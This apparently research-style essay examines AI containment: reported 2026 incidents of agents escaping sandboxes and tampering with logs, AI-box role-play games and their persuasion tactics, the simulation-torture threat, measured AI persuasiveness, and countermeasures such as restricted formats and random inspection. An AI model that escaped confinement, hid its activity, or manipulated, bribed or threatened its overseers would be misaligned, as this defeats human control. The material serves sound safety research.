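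But the builders of these environments were among the best-informed people in the field, and they still left routes open. Anthropic and its partner did not notice theirs for months. The agents also did little to avoid attention. Some tried to tamper with logs or disguise their earlier activity, but they triggered alerts and left long records of their reasoning. A strategically superior system would probably be more patient and leave less evidence. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

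The incidents cannot show whether the number of usable escape routes stops growing as agents become more capable, because they happened in different environments, which the developers later changed. Testing this would require running every model in the same unchanged sandbox and publishing all the results, including those for models that failed to escape. Anthropic's request that testers have a model attack its own sandbox before an evaluation is a step toward such a test, although its purpose is to find and fix flaws.

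## What did the AI-box role-play games show?

Most of the agents in the 2026 incidents got out through software or open connections, but one agent in the British exercise also pressed a project's human maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused, though a far better persuader might have succeeded. Since 2002, people have explored that possibility with the AI-box game, in which one person plays a confined AI and another plays its gatekeeper.

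### The rules and the claim they test

The players type to each other in a private chat for an agreed time, usually at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper decides to let the AI out. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol only after his second game. The only agreed rules in his first two games were secrecy and the two-hour minimum, though he says he also followed what later became the protocol's rules for the AI player.

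The AI player may lie, flatter and threaten within the story, but may not offer or threaten anything real. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so it doesn't count if the AI player tricks them into typing the words. The AI player also decides the facts of the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say the AI has supplied one. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player says what the inspection finds.

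The gatekeeper must keep talking but may resist in any way, including using bad logic, simply refusing, or dropping out of character. In the game's scenario, the gatekeeper has the power and sole authority to release the AI. A gatekeeper who wants a week to think gets no extra time, because the AI player can declare that the week has passed.

Neither player may reveal what was said unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason is that readers who saw the winning argument would say it would never have worked on them. He argues that they can't convince themselves they are immune as long as they don't know what happened.

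The games test a claim that Yudkowsky attributes to the gatekeeper, that not even a superhuman AI could persuade a person who had already decided to refuse. His stated policy in 2002 was to play only against people who wanted to keep such an AI in a box and who said they could not imagine being persuaded. If a human player can persuade such a person, a superhuman AI presumably could too. A win for the gatekeeper wouldn't prove the claim, because someone who holds out against a human may still give in to something much more persuasive.

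### The known games

Yudkowsky won both games in 2002, and the gatekeepers, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, posted the results on a mailing list. His essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* says he later played three more games against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release the AI. These opponents seemed to him more curious than convinced that they could hold out. He won one game and lost two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. *AI-box experiment*, a critical RationalWiki article, points out that his protocol page still lists only his two wins from 2002.

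His success rate fell when the gatekeepers had serious money to lose, but five games are too few to show that the money made the difference. Even if the stakes had no effect, three releases spread at random over five games would include both low-stakes games 30% of the time.

According to Bloom and Multicore, Justin Corwin played the AI in a much longer series of 26 games, with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. They released him in many of the games but not all.

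The player with the most detailed public record is a LessWrong user called Tuxedage. He lost as the AI in January 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes his two wins that September, one in each role. Later that month he lost two games for which each gatekeeper paid $300 and would have paid $750 if Tuxedage had won. In an update, he reports a further win as the AI and an overall record of three wins and three losses. That total appears to include his win as gatekeeper, which would make his record as the AI two wins in five games.

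Three later games also have public accounts. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) reported winning as the AI and published the conversation with the gatekeeper's consent. The log has a gap that the players filled from memory. In 2022, a player called Double lost as the AI and explained the failed plan in *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes losing after about four hours of conversation with Ra, who played the AI.

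Every result in the table is self-reported by one or both players. The last column notes any further support.

| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Money | Outcome | Support for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | AI player pays $10 if kept in | Released | Both players |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | AI player pays $20 if kept in | Released | Both players |
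| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Three people | Gatekeepers offered thousands of dollars for a release | One release, two failures | Yudkowsky, the gatekeeper who released him, and one who did not |
| Probably 2002 | Justin Corwin | 26 people | — | Many releases, some failures | Corwin only |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | One person | — | Kept in | Both players |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | — | Kept in | Tuxedage |
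| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | — | Released | Both players; another person read the log |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 fee, rising to $750 for a release | Kept in | Both players |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $300 fee, rising to $750 for a release | Kept in | Both players; Alexei read the log |
| After September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | — | Released | Tuxedage |
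| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | None | Released | Published log, partly reconstructed |
| 2022 | Double | DaemonicSigil | None | AI player gave up | Double, and a witness |
| About 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | None | Released | Both players |

### What the AI players say

Most of the conversations are secret, so much of what people believe about the winning arguments is guesswork. Yudkowsky has said only that he used no clever trick and "did it the hard way". He rejects the common guesses that he threatened to destroy the world or offered the gatekeeper a trillion dollars, since a gatekeeper could easily keep saying no to either.

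Many of the appeals listed in *AI-box experiment* are moral. The AI player may say that a free AI could save people who are dying, that it is wrong to imprison a conscious being that has done no harm, or that the AI is suffering. A more strategic argument is that someone else will soon build a less careful AI, which only this one can stop.

The 2015 log is the best public evidence that appealing to a gatekeeper's sympathy can work. One player played a friendly AI that desperately wanted its freedom. The gatekeeper had estimated his chance of losing at zero, but he took his role so seriously that he found it hard to step outside the story. One reader concluded that an AI could get out without superhuman intelligence, just by convincing people that it was conscious and not obviously evil.

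Other players try to wear the gatekeeper down or upset them. Tuxedage relies on a prepared script, a fast pace and what he calls emotional trickery. He advises AI players to look for whatever moves their particular opponent. Double threatened to send a stream of disgusting text until the gatekeeper, DaemonicSigil, gave in. The threat was a bluff, and DaemonicSigil replied "Acknowledged."

The AI player can also argue about the game itself, saying that a reported release would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously, so a gatekeeper who cares about those dangers ought to lose. This might persuade someone who would never release a real AI, in which case the result would not be evidence about boxing. Yudkowsky says he did not violate the spirit of the experiment, but outsiders cannot check this without the logs.

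### The threat to simulate the gatekeeper

The most discussed threat comes from Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post *The AI in a box boxes you* (2010). As Bloom and Multicore outline it, the AI threatens to create millions of conscious copies of the gatekeeper, each starting in exactly the gatekeeper's present situation, and to torture them for thousands of years. The gatekeeper then has to wonder whether they are one of the copies.

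Suppose the AI runs *N* copies of the gatekeeper whose experiences so far match the real gatekeeper's. A gatekeeper who thinks they are equally likely to be any of the *N* + 1 people should put the chance of being the real one at 1/(*N* + 1), which is about one in a million if there are a million copies. If the AI tortures every copy that refuses to open the box, refusal looks almost certain to end in torture, so a self-interested gatekeeper seems to have a strong reason to open it.

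The argument assumes that the AI could make copies of the gatekeeper with matching experiences. It would need far more information about the gatekeeper's mind than a typed conversation is likely to supply, and enough computing power to run a million minds. The operators might know that their hardware falls far short of that. A real gatekeeper could also switch the machine off, which would end the simulations and the threat.

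Even if the AI could carry out the torture, it would gain nothing by doing so after the real gatekeeper had refused. It might make the threat credible by committing itself in advance, but it would have little reason to do so against someone it expected to refuse. A simulated gatekeeper cannot free the AI, so the threat succeeds only if the real one gives in. Exact copies would presumably all make the same choice, so a person who decides to give in is also deciding that the real gatekeeper will open the box. Making such a threat also gives the operators excellent evidence that they should not release the AI.

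A frightening threat may still work on someone who doesn't reason it through. It should work best on someone who already believes that a computer could simulate their mind and that they might be such a simulation. Many LessWrong readers take these ideas seriously, which makes them unusually vulnerable. In the game, the threat is much weaker because the gatekeeper knows that no copies exist, so its failure there would show little about a real AI.

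### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* remarks that the AI player seems to win about half the time. This matches the table, where seven of the 14 games outside Corwin's series ended in release. But people are more likely to write about a surprising result than about a gatekeeper who expected to win and did. In the comments on Datawitch's account, two people mention winning as gatekeepers, and one of them suspects that many similar games have gone unreported. If another 86 gatekeeper wins went unreported, the AI player's true win rate would be 7 per cent.

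Tuxedage's impression in 2013 suggests that the AI player won well under half of games. He wrote that there had been "many many" games and that, as far as he knew, only he and Yudkowsky had won as the AI, though he soon added a link to one other victory. He had apparently not heard of Corwin's series, or did not count it. A commenter who described their memory as "extremely fallible" recalled a series, probably Corwin's, in which everyone let the AI out except a fundamentalist Christian woman who considered AI research immoral. Together, these two impressions don't give a reliable win rate.

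Because the logs are secret, outsiders also can't rule out cheating or collusion. One commenter on Datawitch's account points out that a gatekeeper might have taken a bribe, or agreed to report a release in order to publicize the danger. There is no particular evidence that anyone did. The commenter suggested that a trusted third party could read the logs and answer a few such questions without publishing the conversation. Players have some good reasons to want privacy. The conversations can be very personal, and Datawitch thought that expecting publication would have changed what they said.

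One reader of the 2015 log reacted as Yudkowsky had predicted, saying they would never do what the gatekeeper did if they were worried about an unfriendly AI. But publishing the log also let readers see how the game had gone and argue about whether the release was convincing, which they cannot do with Yudkowsky's victories. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

### Where the games make escape too easy

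A gatekeeper in these games knows that releasing the AI will do no harm beyond the money or pride they may lose. This makes it easier to give in to sympathy, curiosity or fatigue. Several people who commented on Datawitch's account were confident that they would not give in with real money at stake, and one offered to risk at least $10,000 against $1,000.

Requiring the gatekeeper to keep talking also helps the AI player. Double's plan depended on a gatekeeper who had to read everything, and a commenter objected that a real gatekeeper would turn away and call for the AI to be shut down. A commenter on *AI Box Experiment Are People Still Interested*, Double's earlier invitation to play, similarly objected to rules that count disengaging as a loss. Tuxedage's rules are even stricter, banning one-letter replies and doing anything else during the conversation.

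Letting the AI player decide the facts also gives that player an advantage. In real confinement, the operators could test the supposed cancer cure and find that it did not work. Alexei worried enough about this rule to insist that the gatekeeper decide the facts instead, and he won. Tuxedage, however, thought the change made only a small difference.

The lack of a real waiting period may matter even more. After the game, people asked SoundLogic whether he still stood by his decision to release the AI, and he said that, after a fair bit of thought, he didn't. He said he had gone through a "let the AI out of the box phase" that lasted quite a while. A rule requiring a wait of several days between asking to open the box and opening it might have prevented the release. In the game, the AI player can skip such a wait with one sentence, which a real AI could not do.

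Most organizations also don't give one person sole authority over their most dangerous decisions. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a forum discussion started by Byzantine Laser, participants compare the gatekeeper with prison staff, who work within a system that checks their decisions. One notes that therapists talk to prisoners without having keys to their cells. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* doubts that Yudkowsky could talk his way out of real confinement in a few hours, despite his record in the game. This seems right, and it suggests that the game's rules contribute a good deal to gatekeepers' decisions to release the AI.

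The choice of players may exaggerate the danger too. The gatekeepers in the table were mostly volunteers from a community that values taking unusual arguments seriously, and some knew their opponents well. Datawitch and Ra, for example, lived together. Tuxedage thought that knowing a gatekeeper helped the AI player tailor arguments, though he also found that Alexei's familiarity with him helped Alexei resist.

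### Where they make escape too hard

The most obvious handicap is that a human plays the AI. Even a talented player has to think of replies while typing, and Tuxedage considered a script essential because there was no time to plan during the game. A superhuman AI could prepare better arguments and adapt them faster. It could also keep trying for months, and each new member of staff would give it another chance. Datawitch was exhausted after four hours, and compared that with having to resist for eight hours every working day.

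A real AI could also offer things that a human player can only describe. Its cure might work, and the operators might come to trust it after several useful inventions. In the game, no sick relative will recover if the gatekeeper accepts the bargain, so some of the strongest temptations are missing. The lack of real consequences therefore weakens both the AI's offers and the gatekeeper's reasons to refuse them, and the games cannot show which effect is larger.

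The scoring is also strict on the AI player. A gatekeeper can accept a dangerous blueprint or give the AI limited internet access and still win, though a real AI would need only one of these mistakes. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since written that persuading the gatekeeper was never the main argument against boxing.

### Would trained staff let it out?

One genuine release is enough to refute the claim that nobody would ever let the AI out. The published 2015 game is the best example because readers can examine it, and the other reported releases are unlikely to all be false. Some sensible people who were sure they would refuse have let the AI out, so a sensible person's ability to say no does not make boxing safe.

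The games also cast doubt on players' predictions of how they would do. Tarwedge had put the chance of losing at zero, and Datawitch had been unable to imagine defeat. Alexei gave Tuxedage a 2 per cent chance and won, but said afterwards that he had come close to losing a couple of times. He added that being unable to think of a persuasive argument was a terrible way to estimate how likely he was to be persuaded. The AI players were overconfident too. Tuxedage put his chances at 90 and 85 per cent in the two games he lost that September.

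This matters to developers because they already employ people to decide whether a model is ready for contact with the outside world. A commenter on Datawitch's account argues that many of these employees probably think nobody could persuade them to approve a model wrongly, and that developers should not rely on this confidence. The games support that advice, but they do not show how often such employees would fail, because none of the gatekeepers in the table was a trained employee who worked under an organization's rules, could consult colleagues and had a career to lose.

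Yudkowsky suggested variants closer to this situation, including a committee that must agree to any release and a gatekeeper who can free the AI but has no right to do so. Researchers would have to run many such games with trained staff, register every game beforehand and publish all the outcomes to get a useful estimate of the release rate. They could now replace the human who plays the AI with an AI system, and experiments have already measured how well such systems persuade people on other subjects. Even a low release rate would apply only to persuaders about as good as the one tested.

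## How persuasive are today's AI systems, and does that defeat a human gatekeeper?

In the role-play games, a person had to imagine what a persuasive AI might say. Researchers have since had real AI systems talk to thousands of people and measured how much those people's views changed. The systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers, but the people they persuaded were not acting as gatekeepers.

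### AI systems against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

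The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the average change in opinion compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Number | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
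| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | About 13 |

The debaters' coaching consisted of practicing against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

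In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

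### Why the AI did better

The AI's main advantage was the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart.

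Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had earlier found similar results in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known psychological techniques did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

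Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average. This counts against the idea that an AI would persuade gatekeepers by finding each one's weakness. However, the models had only survey answers and a few personal details, whereas a confined AI might talk to the same operator every day for months.

### Misleading people who want the right answer

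An operator who asks an AI for advice usually wants the truth. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to that situation in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-option questions. A persuader argued for the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and for the wrong answer on the rest. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

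Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5 per cent of the time and the human persuaders 59.9 per cent. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, they followed Claude 45.7 per cent of the time and the humans 35.4 per cent. But people who took the quiz alone were wrong about 30 per cent of the time, so Claude's misleading arguments raised the error rate by only about 15 percentage points.

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. Some quiz takers stayed confident in the right answer when Claude argued for the wrong one, and they followed its later advice less often. Human persuaders lost no trust in the same situation. People can therefore learn to discount an unreliable AI if they know enough to recognize its errors.

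A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that results varied widely across earlier studies, and attributes this variation largely to differences in context.

### From a changed opinion to an opened box

The people in these experiments had little reason to resist persuasion. Those asked about a policy lost nothing by changing their opinion, and the donors gave up at most £1 that the researchers had just given them. The quiz takers were not allowed to look anything up. A gatekeeper, by contrast, starts with a firm instruction, can consult colleagues, knows which decision to be suspicious of, and could lose their job for making it.

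Knowing that the persuader is an AI may not protect people much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might give unhelpful advice, but bad advice still misled some of them. However, neither warning was as specific as telling employees that a system may want to escape and may say anything that helps it do so.

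A modest average effect could still matter if many people talk to the system. Suppose that employees' willingness to break a rule follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 13 points, and that only those at least four standard deviations above the average would break it. That is about one employee in 32,000. If the AI raised everyone's willingness by 13 points, about one in 740 would break the rule. Almost everyone would still refuse, but the rate of failure would be more than forty times as high. These numbers are only an illustration, and a firm refusal may be much harder to shift than an opinion about policy.

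No published controlled experiment appears to have a model play the boxed AI and a person play its gatekeeper. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) come closest in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, for which they asked eight researchers about the persuasion of staff at AI companies. On average, the researchers thought persuasion by a misaligned AI would add 20 to 30 percentage points to the chance of a decision that weakened human control. Their estimates varied widely, from under 5 points to over 30 for one scenario. These estimates are guesses about hypothetical cases, and the experiments that Levy and colleagues propose have so far involved only AI models.

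### Does persuasion have a ceiling?

Reading speed must limit how much one conversation can persuade someone. In the 2026 experiments, the average shift was about four points larger when the number of claims tripled from about 12 to 37. If that pattern continued, another four points would require about 110 claims in 14 minutes, or eight a minute, which few readers could take in.

Larger models have also brought only gradual gains. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that using ten times as much computation in initial training adds about 1.6 points. Later training can matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. They also mention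 theories that people have hard psychological limits on how far they can be persuaded.

This evidence gives some reason to doubt that a much more capable AI could persuade anyone of anything in a short chat. It doesn't show how persuasive a system could be if it had months to earn a person's trust. An average is also a poor guide to how easily the AI could sway the most persuadable member of staff, who may be the only person it needs to persuade.

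### Sympathy, attachment, belief and money

People may help an AI without being argued into it. In 2022, Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. *Artificial Influence* (2023) recounts how he came to believe that the model was sentient. He published conversations with it and invited a lawyer to represent it. Google dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. LaMDA was far weaker than today's models and probably had no plan to win him over.

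Users' attachment to a model can also put pressure on a whole company. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025. Many users protested, some describing the removal as the loss of a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. These users changed the company's decision without having access to the model's weights.

*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) imagines scientists running an AI sent by aliens. It argues that even in a strict military operation, the staff would go home with their own feelings about the work. Tuxedage advises gatekeepers in the role-play game to resist all sympathy for the AI, but that is a poor rule for real staff if the system might be able to suffer. An employer could instead give staff a formal way to raise concerns about its suffering, so that they can act on those concerns without breaking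 the rules.

*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists friendship, blackmail and bribery among the ways an AI might influence its guards. These are hypothetical, but human spies have betrayed their employers for money or belief. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow for cash and diamonds. Levy and colleagues write that when specialists found password-cracking software on his computer, he said he had installed it to connect a color printer, and a security manager believed him. Ana Montes, an American military intelligence analyst, spied for Cuba for about 16 years out of political conviction.

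A boxed AI without a network connection would find it hard to pay an employee, though it could promise money later or offer information the employee could sell. An outsider who wants the model could bribe an employee without the AI's help.

### Limiting the conversation

In their 2016 survey, *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock and colleagues argued that an untrusted system above some level of intelligence should not hold two-way conversations with people, and that at a higher level still, staff should handle even its log files with great care.

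Shorter and slower messages would reduce persuasion without preventing it. Limiting the AI to about 55 words per reply in the 2026 experiments lowered its effect by 4.2 points, leaving about 70 per cent of it. Similarly, in 2025, a single 200-word message was about two-thirds as persuasive as a full conversation. With these limits, operators would get less explanation and fewer chances to ask follow-up questions. The AI could also spread a long argument over many short messages unless operators limited the total number.

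Fixed answer formats are much stricter. An AI that chooses one of four prepared answers conveys at most two bits per answer, so twenty answers carry at most 40 bits, about as much as eight random letters. This leaves almost no room for emotional appeals or elaborate arguments, but the AI can still choose a false answer that leads the operators into a harmful decision. The operators also have to think of the possible answers beforehand, so they can't ask for an original design or an unfamiliar proof.

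Rotating the readers makes attachment less likely, but a new reader has not learned when to distrust the AI. The quiz results suggest that this experience matters, so readers would need to share a record of the system's errors. Rotation also gives the AI more people to try to persuade. If each of ten readers has an independent 5 per cent chance of giving in, and the AI needs to persuade only one, it has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding. If two particular readers must both agree, the chance falls to 0.25 per cent, though the real figure would be higher if the same argument appealed to both. More readers also cost more, and each has less time to develop expertise.

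If the people who read the AI's messages have no power to release it, none of them can do so on impulse. Those who do have that power could avoid its messages altogether and rely on evidence that others have checked. This slows decisions and leaves the decision-makers with less direct knowledge of the system. A convinced reader could also argue the AI's case to them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the recipient already knows, so a coworker might be more persuasive than the AI. Lemoine had no authority to release LaMDA, but he could take his concerns to the public.

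A waiting period, which the role-play games lacked, would help only partly. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the persuasive effect remained after a month. A delay would help less if the AI could keep talking to the same people during it.

Operators could also have a trusted model rewrite the AI's messages in neutral language, as Levy and colleagues discuss. This would remove flattery and emotional pressure, but a faithful rewrite would keep the factual claims, which seem to account for most of the persuasion. Checking those claims would be more useful. In preliminary tests by Levy and colleagues, AI judges were generally good at detecting manipulation on factual questions when they could see the source documents, but failed without them. Operators who want advice on problems that only the boxed AI understands may have no independent documents to give the judge.

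## Are there constraints that greater intelligence cannot overcome?

An AI that can only choose among four prepared answers has little room to persuade anyone. Optimists about confinement extend this reasoning to every kind of escape, arguing that outcomes depend on each side's options as well as its skill, so a designer who removes enough options can confine a much more capable AI. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on systems that excel in a single field, uses AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 chess program, as its example. The essay expresses great confidence that AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters together won one, but still concludes that superintelligence is not omnipotence.

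### Games with a simple winning strategy

A competent person can hold a perfect player to a draw in games like tic-tac-toe, and can beat one in some other games. Suppose two players have two piles of ten matches. On each turn, a player takes one or more matches from one pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. The second player can always win by taking the same number from the other pile, so a superintelligence that has to move first will lose to a child who knows this strategy.

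Randomness can also protect the weaker side. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on the chess site Lichess, explains that nobody can exploit a player who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability. Operators could likewise choose at random which of an AI's actions to inspect. If they inspect each action with a probability of one in ten and recognize every suspicious action they inspect, an AI that needs 20 suspicious actions to escape has a 12 per cent chance of going undetected.

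In both games, the weaker side can follow a complete strategy without understanding its opponent's plans. Chess is a harder test, because a player with a large advantage still has to play well to win.

### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

Chess engines are now so strong that people often play them "at odds", with the engine missing one or more pieces. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes a player rated about 1,100 who estimated a 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating the engine Stockfish in an ordinary game. When Stockfish played without a rook, this player needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win.

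Much stronger players have played against the odds versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built around a neural network. The table counts a win as one point and a draw as half a point. The time column shows the human player's starting time plus the seconds added after each move. Leela usually took only a second or two per move.

| Date | Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time | Score, Leela first |
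|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Knight | David Navara, grandmaster | Several fast limits | 3–7 |
| By November 2024 | Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 min + 10 s | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Knight | Awonder Liang, world number 42 | Several fast limits | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster rated 2,473 | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Knight | Fabiano Caruana, world number 2 | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5–0.5 |
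| November 2024 to January 2025 | Queen | Players rated over 3,000 for one-minute games on Lichess | 1 min | 363–83 |
| By July 2025 | Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | Rook | 17 players, average rating 2,166 | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Queen, in return for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

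Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) notes that Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings. In games at three minutes plus two seconds per move, Leela scored 25 per cent against Navara and, nine months later, 80 per cent against Liang. By the Elo formula, Leela improved by about 430 points, though this estimate is based on only 16 games.

Liang's result was not a fluke. *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (2024) reports that Leela won 27, drew 11 and lost none of its three-minute games against three of the world's top fifty players. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that an earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, had scored only 7 points out of 21 against grandmasters at the slower speed of the Lenderman games.

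Longer games favored the humans. Benjamin, who had advised IBM's Deep Blue team in 1997, won two games, lost one and drew five. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the odds programs, reported the result in the forum discussion *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. He described the last game as a miraculous draw for Leela from a losing position.

The rook games in November 2025 are probably the most reliable, because the players competed in person at a Jerusalem chess club, which ruled out cheating, and could win money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that everyone who won a game had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish. Some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. These players had to play almost perfectly to win with an extra rook, even though it should win easily in theory.

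In the 2026 challenge, the organizer offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore Leela after it had given up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Xiong succeeded, and that even Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day.

### How much rating a piece is worth

A handicap's value depends heavily on how much time the players have. After the Jerusalem event, the organizers estimated that a player would need a rating of about 2,400 from FIDE, the international chess federation, to score evenly against Leela at rook odds in long games, and about 2,600 at knight odds. Computer rating lists put the best engines at around 3,600, but nobody has properly matched their scale to human ratings. If the two scales were equivalent, a missing knight would offset about 1,000 points in long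 games and a missing rook about 1,200.

In three-minute games, a missing rook offsets only about 700 rating points, since Leela performed at about 2,900 without one against elite players. A missing queen offsets about 1,200, because a player of roughly international master strength (about 2,400) can score evenly against Leela at those odds. Once an engine is missing material, losing more weakens it less. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) puts each extra point of material at roughly 70 rating points, counting a knight as 3, a rook as 4.6 and a queen as 9.

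For a person playing chess with an extra rook against the engine Lc0, moving from three-minute games to 90-minute games was worth about 600 rating points. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that extra time helps the weaker player, who has the extra material, much more than it helps the stronger one. Operators of a boxed AI can often take days over a decision, which is an advantage if they use the time.

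### How training moved the line

A decade ago, the best chess engine could barely compete with players rated about 2,100 in long games if it started without a knight. Today the best engine can give the same handicap to players rated about 2,600. Part of this progress came from faster computers and stronger engines, but the largest recent gains came from programming the engine Leela to exploit the kinds of mistakes people make.

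*One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that the odds project spent its first year using ordinary networks with a setting called contempt, which favors moves that work well against a weaker opponent. Volunteers then trained new networks on games where Leela gave odds to a program that imitated strong human players. The resulting engine avoids exchanging pieces, even when doing so makes its position slightly worse, and steers towards unfamiliar positions where people are more likely to make mistakes.

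Deeper calculation can make a chess engine play worse when it starts the game without one of its pieces. Kaufman (2025) explains in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that if the engine looks far enough ahead, it finds that every move loses, so it chooses the one that would hold out longest against a perfect opponent. His team therefore limited Leela to 800 positions per move when it played without a queen. When it played without a knight, they used 20,000, and later 30,000.

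A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* with a Lichess rating of about 2,100 beat Stockfish on the first try when it played without a rook, but kept losing to the version of Leela that starts without a queen, a much bigger handicap. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, writes that Nakamura had also expected the missing rook to matter more than it did.

This history supports both sides of the debate about boxing. Taking one piece from his opponent let Benjamin win a match he would have had no realistic chance of winning on equal terms. But a designer who chose a safe handicap based on the engines of early 2024 would have been badly wrong by the end of that year. An AI could improve its chances of escape in the same way, by learning how its operators make mistakes, without discovering anything new about computers.

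The human players also had to work without help. If they could have consulted Stockfish, an extra rook would have been more than enough. An essay on the blog Windows On Theory argues more generally that people in conflict with AI can use every tool they have, including other AI systems. Operators could have such systems check a boxed AI's work, though they would need good reason to trust those systems.

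### Limits from mathematics and physics

Some limits don't depend on the defender's skill. The clearest example is the one-time pad, a method of encryption that combines a message with a random key of the same length. The sender and receiver must keep the key secret and use it only once. In the 1940s, Claude Shannon proved that an eavesdropper who sees only the encrypted text learns nothing about the message except its maximum length. If the intercepted text is ten letters long, each possible ten-letter message has a key that would have produced it, and every key is equally likely. More intelligence doesn't help, because the text contains no other information about the message.

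Most modern encryption uses much shorter keys, often of 256 bits, and relies on there being too many to try. Physics gives a rough idea of how hard trying them all would be. According to Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature (300 K), this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Suppose that testing a key erases just one bit, which is far less than any real computer would need:

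- There are 2²⁵⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, possible keys.
- Testing them all would take at least 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules.
- The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year.
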